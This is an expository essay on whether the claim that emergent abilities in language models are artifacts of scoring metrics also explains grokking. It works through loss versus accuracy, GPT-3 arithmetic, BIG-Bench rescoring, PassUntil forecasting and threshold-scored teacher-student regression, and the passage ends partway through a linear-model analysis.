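# Does the metric-artifact critique of emergent abilities also dissolve grokking?

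## Emergent abilities, grokking and the charge of artifact

In grokking, a neural network gets its training examples right early in training but gets unseen examples right only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, in small networks learning arithmetic tables. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, with little sign of them in the smaller models' scores. Both findings rest on curves that stay flat for a long stretch and then climb. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the climbs in language models come from the way researchers score the answers. Whether this metric-artifact critique also applies to grokking depends on what one means by grokking and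 on what changing the scoring method can remove.

### Accuracy and loss

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to do better on a set of examples called the training set. Researchers hold back other examples, the test set, to check whether the network generalizes, meaning it also does well on examples it wasn't trained on. A network learning to add might train on 2 + 3 and 4 + 1, then be tested on 3 + 4.

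Accuracy is the share of examples a model gets right. When an answer is several tokens long (tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), researchers often use exact-match accuracy, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the correct sum is 7314, an answer of 7315 scores zero, the same as a completely wrong answer.

A model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible answer. The logarithm of the correct answer's probability is the log-likelihood, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Lower is better, and the loss has no upper limit. If a network grows more confident in wrong answers, its loss keeps rising even after its accuracy has reached zero.

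For tasks with numerical answers, the usual loss is the mean squared error. Suppose a model predicts 2.5 where the truth is 3, and 4 where the truth is 5. The squared errors are 0.25 and 1, and their mean is 0.625. Threshold accuracy is instead the fraction of predictions whose absolute error is below a chosen cutoff. The same two predictions have a threshold accuracy of 0% with a cutoff of 0.4, 50% with a cutoff of 0.75, and 100% with a cutoff of 1.5.

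Accuracy and loss can diverge. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, imagines a model whose probability on the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while some wrong answer stays slightly ahead. Its accuracy stays at zero while its cross-entropy falls from 4.6 to 0.8. Conversely, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, point out that a network can classify everything correctly and still have a loss above zero, because accuracy requires only that the right answer have the largest output.

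### Emergence across models

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend. They plot performance against model scale, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training or, with much the same result, by the number of parameters. Each point is a separate model. Performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it, as it did for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on three-digit addition.

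Their history of the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses, shows more clearly why this surprised people. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters, and its developers named the architecture and the training objective as possible reasons. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, so more scale had been enough.

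The scale at which an ability appears varies between model families, though. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA stayed close to chance, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Comparisons between smaller and larger models are most reliable within one family.

### Grokking within one network

Power and colleagues worked with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. If that value is 97, then 90 + 20 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. To divide x by y, one finds the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The full division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since y cannot be zero.

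For each run, they trained the network on a random share of the equations and kept the rest for testing (they call this "validation", while most later authors write "test"). In their best-known run, on division, they trained on half of the equations. The network was a small transformer, the architecture that language models use, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It received each equation as five tokens, and they computed loss and accuracy only on the last token, the answer. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, with nothing in the input to indicate that 5 follows 4, so the network could learn the order of the numbers only from the equations.

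This design avoids several complications in the study of language models. Training and test pairs come from the same table, so, as Zhao notes, a network cannot be failing on the test pairs because they are a different kind of input. The answer is a single token, so the network doesn't have to get several digits right at once. The numbers are only symbols, so if the answer is 13, 12 is as wrong as 80. The only natural partial credit is the probability that the network assigns to the correct token.

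Training accuracy came close to perfect while test accuracy stayed near chance, about one in 97 here. Test accuracy then climbed to near perfect too, which in the best-known run took about a thousand times as many training steps. Power and colleagues found this pattern typical when the training set was close to the smallest that let the network generalize within the steps allowed. With more data, the training and test curves were closer together.

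A grokking plot shows one network over its training steps, whereas an emergence plot shows many models that developers trained separately. This difference is larger than the similar curves suggest. A single network goes through the jump in grokking, which no model in an emergence plot does, so a researcher can save the network's parameters along the way and inspect them.

### Three claims about grokking, two about emergence

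Power and colleagues wrote that accuracy "suddenly begins to increase from chance level" long after the network has fitted its training data. They were making two claims, that the improvement comes late and that it is fast. Later authors have added a third claim, about what happens inside the network.

The delay is the gap in training time between success on the training examples and success on the test examples. Zhao defines it as the step at which test accuracy first reaches some threshold, divided by the step at which training accuracy first does. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) subtracts instead, with the threshold at 99%. If a network reaches 99% on its training set at step 1,000 and on its test set at step 50,000, the delay is 50 on the first definition and 49,000 steps on the second. Both depend on the threshold, and Zhao warns that moving it from 95% to 99% can change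 the result. The 2026 study sensibly reports runs that never reach 99% separately, but its average delays therefore cover only the networks that reached 99% before the step budget ran out.

A jump is a rise that is short compared with the period before it. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, remarked that the delay had received considerable attention and the suddenness very little, and they proposed a way to measure the two apart. They fit the same S-shaped curve to the training accuracy and to the test accuracy. Each fit yields a midpoint, *t*, and a steepness, *s*. The relative grokking gap is then

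*m* = *t*(test) / *t*(train) − 1,

and the relative sharpness is *s*(test) / *s*(train). Suppose training accuracy makes its climb in 500 steps and test accuracy makes the same climb in 5,000. The relative sharpness is 0.1. The test curve may look like a cliff on a plot of a million steps, and it is still ten times more gradual than the training curve. In both settings that Miller and colleagues examined, a linear model and a small network learning parity (whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones), longer gaps went with gentler rises. That is reason enough not to treat lateness and suddenness as one property.

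The third claim is that the network changes how it works. Zhao illustrates this with arithmetic modulo 5. A network trained on 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 can store the three answers in something like a lookup table, or it can compute the sum. The training loss may be zero either way, but only a network that computes the sum can be expected to answer 1 for 2 + 4, which was not in its training data. On this view, grokking is the change from storing answers to computing them. In Kumar and colleagues' account, the network first fits the data using its initial internal features (lazy training) and only later changes those features to suit the task (feature learning).

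None of the three claims entails the others. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes high training accuracy, the learning of a useful feature and high test accuracy as "distinct events", and adds that the gaps between them can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that a model's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

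"Grokking" can also refer to either of two patterns, which Kumar and colleagues distinguish. Grokking in accuracy, the form most people have met, is a late rise in test accuracy. In grokking in loss, which involves no right-or-wrong scoring, the test loss stays flat or rises while the training loss falls, and comes down only later.

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post that discusses emergence, grokking and the critique together, has an example that helps distinguish the two. An athlete in training jumps a little higher every week, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for months and then rises sharply. A coach who had measured the height of each jump, instead of only counting cleared hurdles, could have predicted roughly when the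 rise would come.

### What it would take to dissolve a transition

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a nonlinear or all-or-nothing metric can make steady improvement across a model family look sharp and unpredictable, and that a linear or continuous metric makes the steady improvement visible again. The comparison uses the same models and answers and changes only the scoring rule. They directed this critique at earlier reports of emergence and expressly did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their argument is about scale, but others soon applied it to training time. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, cite it as a reason to study grokking through the loss.

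A jump in accuracy can be attributed to the metric if the same outputs improve steadily on a continuous score over the range where the jump occurs. Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about exact match, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and is not helped by partial credit for 37. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the model itself changed abruptly, because gradual changes in its output probabilities can produce a sudden gain in usefulness.

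Unpredictability is harder to explain away. A smooth curve drawn afterwards removes it only if a forecaster could have used the smaller models' values on that curve to predict the scale at which exact-match accuracy would rise sharply. Wei, writing after the release of GPT-4, had seen no substantial evidence of such forecasts.

The delay in grokking is an artifact of the metric if test performance, measured on a continuous score, improved alongside training performance and only crossed the threshold for success late. If test loss also falls late, changing the metric does not remove the delay.

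No score can show whether the mechanism changed, because two networks can give identical answers and compute them differently. Internal evidence that the late network uses the same features as the early one, and has merely refitted them, would count against a change. The mechanism can also change gradually, since a network can move from a memorized table to a general rule in very small steps.

The first test in any case is to replace accuracy with cross-entropy or mean squared error. If the score has a cutoff, one can also move the cutoff and see whether the transition moves or vanishes. The axis can be tested too, since a logarithmic scale squeezes late progress into a narrow strip. Wei defends the logarithmic axis for emergence by arguing that developers increase model size by multiples, as with PaLM's 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Training steps increase one at a time, so a logarithmic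 axis in a grokking plot needs a different justification.

Averaging can also mislead, sometimes in the opposite direction, by making abrupt changes look smooth. If a thousand test examples each flip from wrong to right at different times, average accuracy rises gradually even though each example changes abruptly. Barez and colleagues make this point about language models, whose overall loss can fall smoothly while individual capabilities appear abruptly. Researchers therefore have to look at examples individually or in small groups before calling a process smooth.

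The remaining approach is to examine the network's internals. Researchers do this with progress measures, quantities computed from those internals that change gradually before the network's behaviour does. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers usually derive these measures by analysing the finished network, then apply them to copies saved earlier in training, so the measures are only as good as that analysis. The survey still lists as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a genuine change of mechanism.

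## Addition in GPT-3: a jump that a continuous metric removes

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt before a new question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported a significant jump between the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion. On three-digit addition, the 6-billion-parameter model got 1% of sums right, the 13-billion one 8% and the 175-billion one 80%, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The largest model did much worse on longer sums, getting 25.5% of four-digit and 9.3% of five-digit additions right, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

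Schaeffer and colleagues chose GPT-3's arithmetic as their main test case. They first showed in theory how such a jump could arise in a model family that improves steadily at predicting each token.

### From the loss on one token to exact match

The derivation starts with the cross-entropy loss per token. In many model families this loss falls smoothly as the models grow, and researchers often describe the fall with a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the loss by the same factor. For a model with *N* parameters,

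*L*(*N*) = (*N* / *c*)^*α*,

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative, so that more parameters give a lower loss. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration. Their argument needs the loss to fall smoothly and predictably, whatever the exact curve.

Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the model's probability for the correct token:

*p*(*N*) = exp(−*L*(*N*)).

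Now suppose that a correct answer has *k* tokens and that the model gets each of them right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

exact match ≈ *p*^*k* = exp(−*k* *L*(*N*)).

The average number of wrong tokens is *k*(1 − *p*). This is roughly the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. For a five-token answer, the two scores compare as follows.

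| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Exact match on five tokens | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising *p* by one percentage point always lowers the expected number of wrong tokens by 0.05, but it adds about 0.3 points to exact match when *p* is 0.5 and more than 3 points when *p* is 0.9. Exact match therefore hides most early progress and magnifies later progress.

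How abrupt the jump looks on a plot depends on which models the developer trained. Suppose that every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, and that the smallest model has a *p* of 0.25. Exact match on five tokens then starts slowly and climbs steadily, from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% over four tenfold increases. If the developer had trained only the first two models and the last, the plot would jump from 3% to 65%. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as a contributing cause, along with the metric and the size of the test set.

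"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges that tokens are not independent. When numbers are added, carries link neighbouring digits, so mistakes may cluster in the same answers. This would make exact match higher than *p*^*k*, the rate expected if each of *k* digits were independently correct with probability *p*. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every digit or no digit right, exact match equals *p* and does not distort per-digit accuracy. The value of *p* also depends on the task. If GPT-3's 80% on three-digit sums came from a fixed probability per digit, the formula would predict about 75% on four-digit sums. The model scored 25.5%, so the individual digits must also have been harder to get right in longer sums.

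A multiple-choice question doesn't require a sequence of correct tokens, but its usual score can still produce a jump. The score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, moving the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, only moves from 0.26 to 0.24. This part of the argument answers an earlier objection from Wei and colleagues, who noted that exact match on long answers could disguise small cumulative gains as emergence, but called this explanation incomplete because classification tasks show emergence too.

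### Scoring GPT-3's answers twice

By March 2023, outside researchers could query four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had these models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same answers both by exact match and by token edit distance.

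As model size increased, exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit answers stayed low and then rose sharply, while edit distance fell smoothly. As the derivation predicts, each additional digit cut exact-match accuracy by roughly a constant factor, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to answer length.

Schaeffer and colleagues next tested whether the smaller models' near-zero scores were really zero. A model with a *p* of 0.25 gets a five-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it has a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. When they generated more questions, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, though the small models were very rarely right.

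Berti and colleagues object to how the paper plots this second result. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the curve looks smooth. They are right that testing on more questions does not make the rise in accuracy more gradual, but it does undermine the claim that the ability was absent from the smaller models, which is half of what "emergent" means.

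They also find the edit-distance curves more irregular than the word "smooth" suggests. Four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth, and their spacing makes a jump hard to establish too. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next one down, while the other gaps are about fourfold and fivefold, so an ordinary S-shaped curve would look like a leap at the end.

Their other complaint is about edit distance itself. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one token away but wrong by 7,000. Edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic skill, but it is a sensible choice for explaining the jump, because an answer is an exact match precisely when its edit distance is zero. Numerical closeness has no such connection to exact match, since an answer of 9725 is off by one and fails just as 2724 does.

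Wei also argues that any scheme of partial credit would be arbitrary. He worries about incentives too, because researchers build models to do well on whatever benchmarks measure. But he grants that a smooth metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the exact score. He suggests they might do this by measuring loss and accuracy on a series of small models, extrapolating the loss to a large model, and converting the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy. He leaves open whether this would work.

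He also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The formula above cannot produce that shape, because *p*^*k* rises whenever *p* does. A fall in exact match means something in the answers got worse, or the formula's assumptions have failed.

### Which metrics show jumps in BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query other companies' models, so their second test used published results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They reasoned that if the models caused the jumps, a model family that jumped on a task should do so under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps caused by the scoring should appear mainly under a few metrics.

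"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses an emergence score from the BIG-Bench project to find possible cases of emergence. The score divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the median change from one model size to the next, and it is negative if performance falls. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, emergence appeared under only 4 of the 39, and two of those, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

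This result depends on the cutoff for a high emergence score. Berti and colleagues report that it was 100, and argue that scores between 20 and 100 might also count as emergence. In their example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The 92% from the hand-compiled list does not depend on this cutoff, but it needs to be compared with how often BIG-Bench uses each metric, since most reports of emergence would involve the most common metrics even if the choice of metric had no effect.

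Rescoring the same outputs avoids that problem, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for Google's LaMDA because BIG-Bench had stored its outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. This is better evidence than the count of metrics, but it covers only three tasks, according to Berti and colleagues.

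Chance may also account for some of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families give about a million curves to search, although the three figures multiply to 88,000. Either way, noise alone will make a few curves look like jumps.

### Jumps made on purpose

In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. As the narrow layer got wider, the average squared error on test images fell smoothly. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the same autoencoders' ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as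 the layer widened. In regression, such a cutoff can also produce a sudden jump in a single network's training curve.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reproduces the jump in image classifiers by requiring several correct answers in a row. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size when each image counted separately. When a trial counted only if the network classified every image in a short sequence correctly, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly. An older type of image network behaved the same way on handwritten digits. A network that is right 70% of the time on single digits gets ten out of ten in about 3% of trials, and one that is right 90% of the time does so in about 35%.

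These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not whether a particular jump in a language model arose that way. In a May 2023 version of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final version, they weakened this to possibly responsible for some of the claimed abilities, and allowed that others might appear abruptly for other reasons.

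### Tasks whose steps nobody can list

In a post on the blog Windows on Theory subtitled "Fundamental, Mirage, or both?", Boaz Barak compares emergence to clearing a hurdle and in effect answers "both". He agrees that the jump in performance is a mirage insofar as it comes from counting only cleared hurdles. The analogy works well because we can measure how high a person jumps and we know that the bar is at one metre.

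Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, offer neither advantage. They consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Such a task is a logical AND of its steps. Barak takes this from Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation, where exact match is the AND of *k* correct tokens, but draws a different lesson from it. We know the steps of addition in advance, because they are the digits of the answer, but we may not know how to split a hard proof or a large program into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it.

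Even a precise prediction of a model's success rate per step is of little use for forecasting whether it will complete a task if the number of steps is unknown. A model that succeeds at each step with probability 0.95 completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. Barak concludes that even a perfect prediction of a future model's loss may not be enough to predict which tasks it will solve beyond those that a model with a tenth of the training computation can already solve.

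This claim is about forecasting and doesn't contradict the critique's account of sharpness. Each step may well improve smoothly, but if the steps are unknown, their progress can still surprise everyone. This is also why it is harder to produce the actual forecast Wei asks for than to produce a smooth curve.

### Smooth probabilities, erratic multiple-choice scores

Forecasting turned out to be difficult even where the steps are understood. Schaeffer, the critique's first author, returned to the problem a year later with Schoelkopf and other colleagues. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It followed each question's score from the log-likelihood of the correct option to the final grade, and checked at every stage how closely the score tracked training compute.

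On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, the correlation between log-likelihood and computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. A language model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary, so evaluators keep only the probabilities of the listed options and rescale them to add up to one. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the rescaled probabilities into right-or-wrong grades lowered the correlations further.

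Rescaling makes the grade harder to forecast because the grade then depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. After rescaling, the correct option has 40%, the largest share, and the answer is graded right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04, one wrong option 0.05 and the other two 0.01 each. The loss on the correct option has fallen from 3.9 to 3.2, but its rescaled share has dropped to 36% and the answer is now graded wrong. The study found that the probabilities of the wrong options usually rise along with that of the correct option, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not cancel these movements, because a shift between two wrong options affects the grade only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct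 option.

The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, but it does not solve this problem because it also uses the rescaled probabilities. A continuous score can therefore remove the sharpness of a transition without making it predictable.

Other work suggests that irregular scaling is widespread. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, looking for a simple relation that predicts a model's score on a task from its loss on general text. They found one for 18 tasks, or 39%. Among the rest, some scores jumped suddenly, some got worse with scale, some rose and fell, and some were too noisy to show any trend. The experimental setup also mattered. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scaled cleanly in one group's experiments and erratically in those of another group, which used a different number of answer choices.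 *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce such irregularities without eliminating them, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task scores a challenge.

### PassUntil: measuring very rare successes

For tasks that a model cannot pass by guessing, researchers can keep the strict metric and still see progress on the plateau. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, agree with Wei that a smooth substitute does not explain a sudden rise in the score people care about. They pursued Schaeffer and colleagues' other idea, finer resolution. Schaeffer and colleagues had added more questions, while Hu, Liu and colleagues added more attempts per question.

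Their method, PassUntil, samples answers from the model until a fixed number *r* of them pass, usually one or two. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. With *r* = 1, a model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 scores 0.00005, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly record zero. The team stopped at about 100,000 attempts. With so many attempts, a model could pass by lucky guessing, so in a task that asks which film a string of emojis represents, they removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It".

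They trained two series of models from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and tried to predict the largest model's success rate from those of the smaller models. Their formula for the success rate has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match, exp(−*cN*^−*α*) with a positive *α*. If the formula holds, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log *N* gives a straight line that can be extended to larger models. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the 2.4-billion-parameter model in the first series and measured 5.990%.

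That was their best result. In the second series the forecasts were about 3% too high on HumanEval, 2% on questions about dates and 19% on the emoji task, which researchers often cite as an example of emergence. These are good forecasts for success rates of a few per cent or less. But the largest model used for fitting had 1.5 billion parameters, so the extrapolation covered less than a doubling in size. Wei's complaint was that some abilities are unpredictable even from models with half the computation, and these forecasts answer it for a few tasks at small scale.

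GPT-3's three-digit addition scores allow a rough check over a longer range of model sizes. The models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters score 1%, 8% and 80%, and the negative logarithms of those accuracies are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. A power law fitted to the first two negative logarithms predicts an accuracy of about 72% for the largest model, against the actual 80%. Rounding in the two smaller scores could put the prediction anywhere from 60% to 83%, and it is easier to choose a formula that fits once the results are known. Even so, the jump from 8% to 80% is close to what a steady power law would give.

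PassUntil also produced curves that do not fit the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model must learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success grew faster and faster relative to the straight line, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models failed so completely that some estimates were missing. Hu and colleagues could fit the accelerating curves after the fact but did not claim to predict them.

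The need to get several steps right cannot explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the power law, growth in success on the whole task slows relative to that law as models get larger, because the easy steps drive progress at first and the hardest step later limits it. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that can each solve the task on their own. If one circuit starts out worse but improves faster with scale, growth speeds up when it overtakes the others. This idea comes from an explanation of grokking in which a circuit that generalizes takes over from one that memorizes. Two such circuits fit the curves better than a single power law does, but the added flexibility would improve any formula's fit. Hu and colleagues did not look for the circuits inside the models.

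### What the critique needs

The critique works for GPT-3's addition because a continuous score of the same answers improves while exact match is still close to zero. Both metrics must score the same answers, because changing the prompt can also change the score substantially. GPT-3's largest model got 34.2% of three-digit sums right with no examples in the prompt and about 80% with a few. Zhao recommends varying the prompt and removing the examples as separate checks on a claim of emergence.

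The continuous score also has to track whatever is keeping exact match low. Suppose that in a five-token answer, the model's probability on four easy tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.99 while the fifth stays at 0.01. The average loss falls smoothly from 1.5 to 0.9, but exact match remains below 1%. If the fifth token then improved abruptly, we could not have predicted it from the earlier fall in average loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) therefore uses the largest loss on any single token as the continuous counterpart of exact match, and separately trained models still fall into distinct clusters on that score. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not others.

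Finally, the improvement has to be steady through the whole apparent plateau. For the critique to apply to grokking, test loss would have to fall steadily during the long stretch in which test accuracy stays near chance.

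## Regression scored by a threshold: grokking that the scoring rule creates

In some tasks with numerical answers, the test loss falls steadily while test accuracy stays low. These tasks have no natural definition of a correct answer, so researchers who want an accuracy curve use threshold accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if its error is below a chosen cutoff. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with their autoencoders. The metric-artifact critique then applies to grokking almost unchanged.

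### A student network, a teacher and a cutoff

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) set out to produce grokking outside arithmetic. One of their tasks uses two small networks, each with five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. The teacher network has random weights that never change, and its outputs on random inputs serve as the correct answers. The student network trains on 100 of these examples and is tested on another 100.

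Liu and colleagues imitated classification by counting a prediction as correct if its error was below 0.01. They varied the size of the student's starting weights and the strength of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. When the starting weights were half the standard size, the student generalized quickly at every strength of weight decay. When they were twice the standard size, the result depended on weight decay. Without it, the student fitted its training examples but failed to generalize in 100,000 steps. With weak decay, test accuracy rose long after training accuracy, as in grokking, and with strong decay it rose sooner.

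Liu and colleagues explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. Many students with large weights fit the training examples, but good generalization is concentrated around a particular smaller size. A student whose weights start too large fits the data first, and weight decay then slowly shrinks them to that size. If the size shrinks as exp(−*γt*), where *γ* is the strength of weight decay, then going from a starting size *w*₀ to the right size *w*ᶜ takes a time of log(*w*₀/*w*ᶜ)/*γ*. Halving *γ* should therefore double the wait, and in their measurements the time to 95% test accuracy was indeed inversely proportional to *γ*. The time to 95% training accuracy did not depend on *γ*.

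This explains why generalization comes late, but not why it comes suddenly, since the weights shrink gradually. The cutoff is a likely cause of the suddenness, though only for this task. In another *Omnigrok* experiment, a network learned to predict a property of molecules, and Liu and colleagues plotted its loss without a cutoff. With 200 training examples and starting weights three times the standard size, the test loss still dropped sharply at around step 10,000.

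### One training run at several cutoffs

Kumar and colleagues repeated the teacher-student task and, in an appendix, scored a single training run at several cutoffs. Test accuracy rose long after training accuracy at some cutoffs, but the delay disappeared at others, even though the predictions were the same. The student's training and test losses fell together throughout, and they concluded that the grokking on this task was "a mirage" produced by choosing a cutoff that gives a striking plot.

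A cutoff could create the appearance of grokking. Suppose both errors fall quickly at first and then level off, with the test error always a little higher. The training error falls below 0.1 at step 1,000 and the test error at step 1,200. The curves are almost flat near 0.01, so the training error falls below that level at step 5,000 and the test error only at step 50,000. The student seems to generalize at once with a cutoff of 0.1 but to grok with a cutoff of 0.01. If the test error settles at 0.005, the student seems never to generalize with a cutoff of 0.001.

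Kumar and colleagues use this result to argue for studying the loss instead of accuracy, but they are not entirely consistent about what the loss shows. Elsewhere in the same appendices, they count the teacher-student task as grokking based on its loss curves, because "the key is delayed generalization". The two readings can be reconciled, because two losses can fall together while still some distance apart, and even a modest distance produces a delay when the curves are shallow. A model whose losses can be calculated exactly helps to determine how much of the delay comes from the cutoff.

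### A linear model with an exact solution

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reduces the teacher-student task to its simplest form. The teacher and the student have no hidden layers, and each outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the basic version has one output and no weight decay.

Let *T* be the teacher's list of weights and *S* the student's. Everything depends on the difference between them,

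*D* = *S* − *T*.

For an input *x*, the student's error is *D* · *x*, each entry of *D* times the matching entry of *x*, added up. The test loss is the average squared error over all possible inputs. For inputs of this kind, it is simply the squared length of *D*:

*L*(test) = ‖*D*‖².

The training loss is the average squared error over the training examples only, which is

*L*(train) = *D*ᵀΣ*D*,

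where the matrix Σ records how much the training inputs vary in each direction. This is also a squared length of *D*, but one that gives more weight to some directions than to others. A random sample never varies equally in all directions. An error in a direction where the sample hardly varies adds little to the training loss, but it counts in full towards the test loss.

Training reduces the training loss, so the student's error shrinks fastest in the directions where the training inputs vary most. If the inputs have variance *ν* in some direction, the squared error in that direction shrinks as exp(−4*ηνt*), where *η* is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and *t* is the number of steps. Suppose there are only two directions, with variances of 2 and 0.1, and the squared error in each starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, after 250 steps the first error is almost zero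 and the second is 0.37. The test loss is then 0.37, but the training loss is 0.037, because it weights each squared error by the variance in that direction.

With many input dimensions and many training examples, the spread of these variances depends only on *λ*, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. The variances lie between (1 − √*λ*)² and (1 + √*λ*)². At *λ* = 0.1, with ten examples per dimension, the range is 0.47 to 1.73. At *λ* = 0.9 it is 0.003 to 3.8, so the student learns some directions extremely slowly. If *λ* is above 1, there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the sample does not vary at all in some directions. The student never corrects its errors in those directions, and the test loss, which starts at about 1, levels off at 1 − 1/*λ*.

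Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff *ε*. Because the errors follow a normal distribution whose variance is the loss, accuracy is an exact function of the loss:

accuracy = erf(√(*ε* / 2*L*)).

Here erf is the error function, which in this formula gives the probability that a normally distributed error of variance *L* is smaller than √*ε*. The same formula holds for training and test accuracy, each with its own loss.

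| Loss | Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.001 | Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 68% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 100% |

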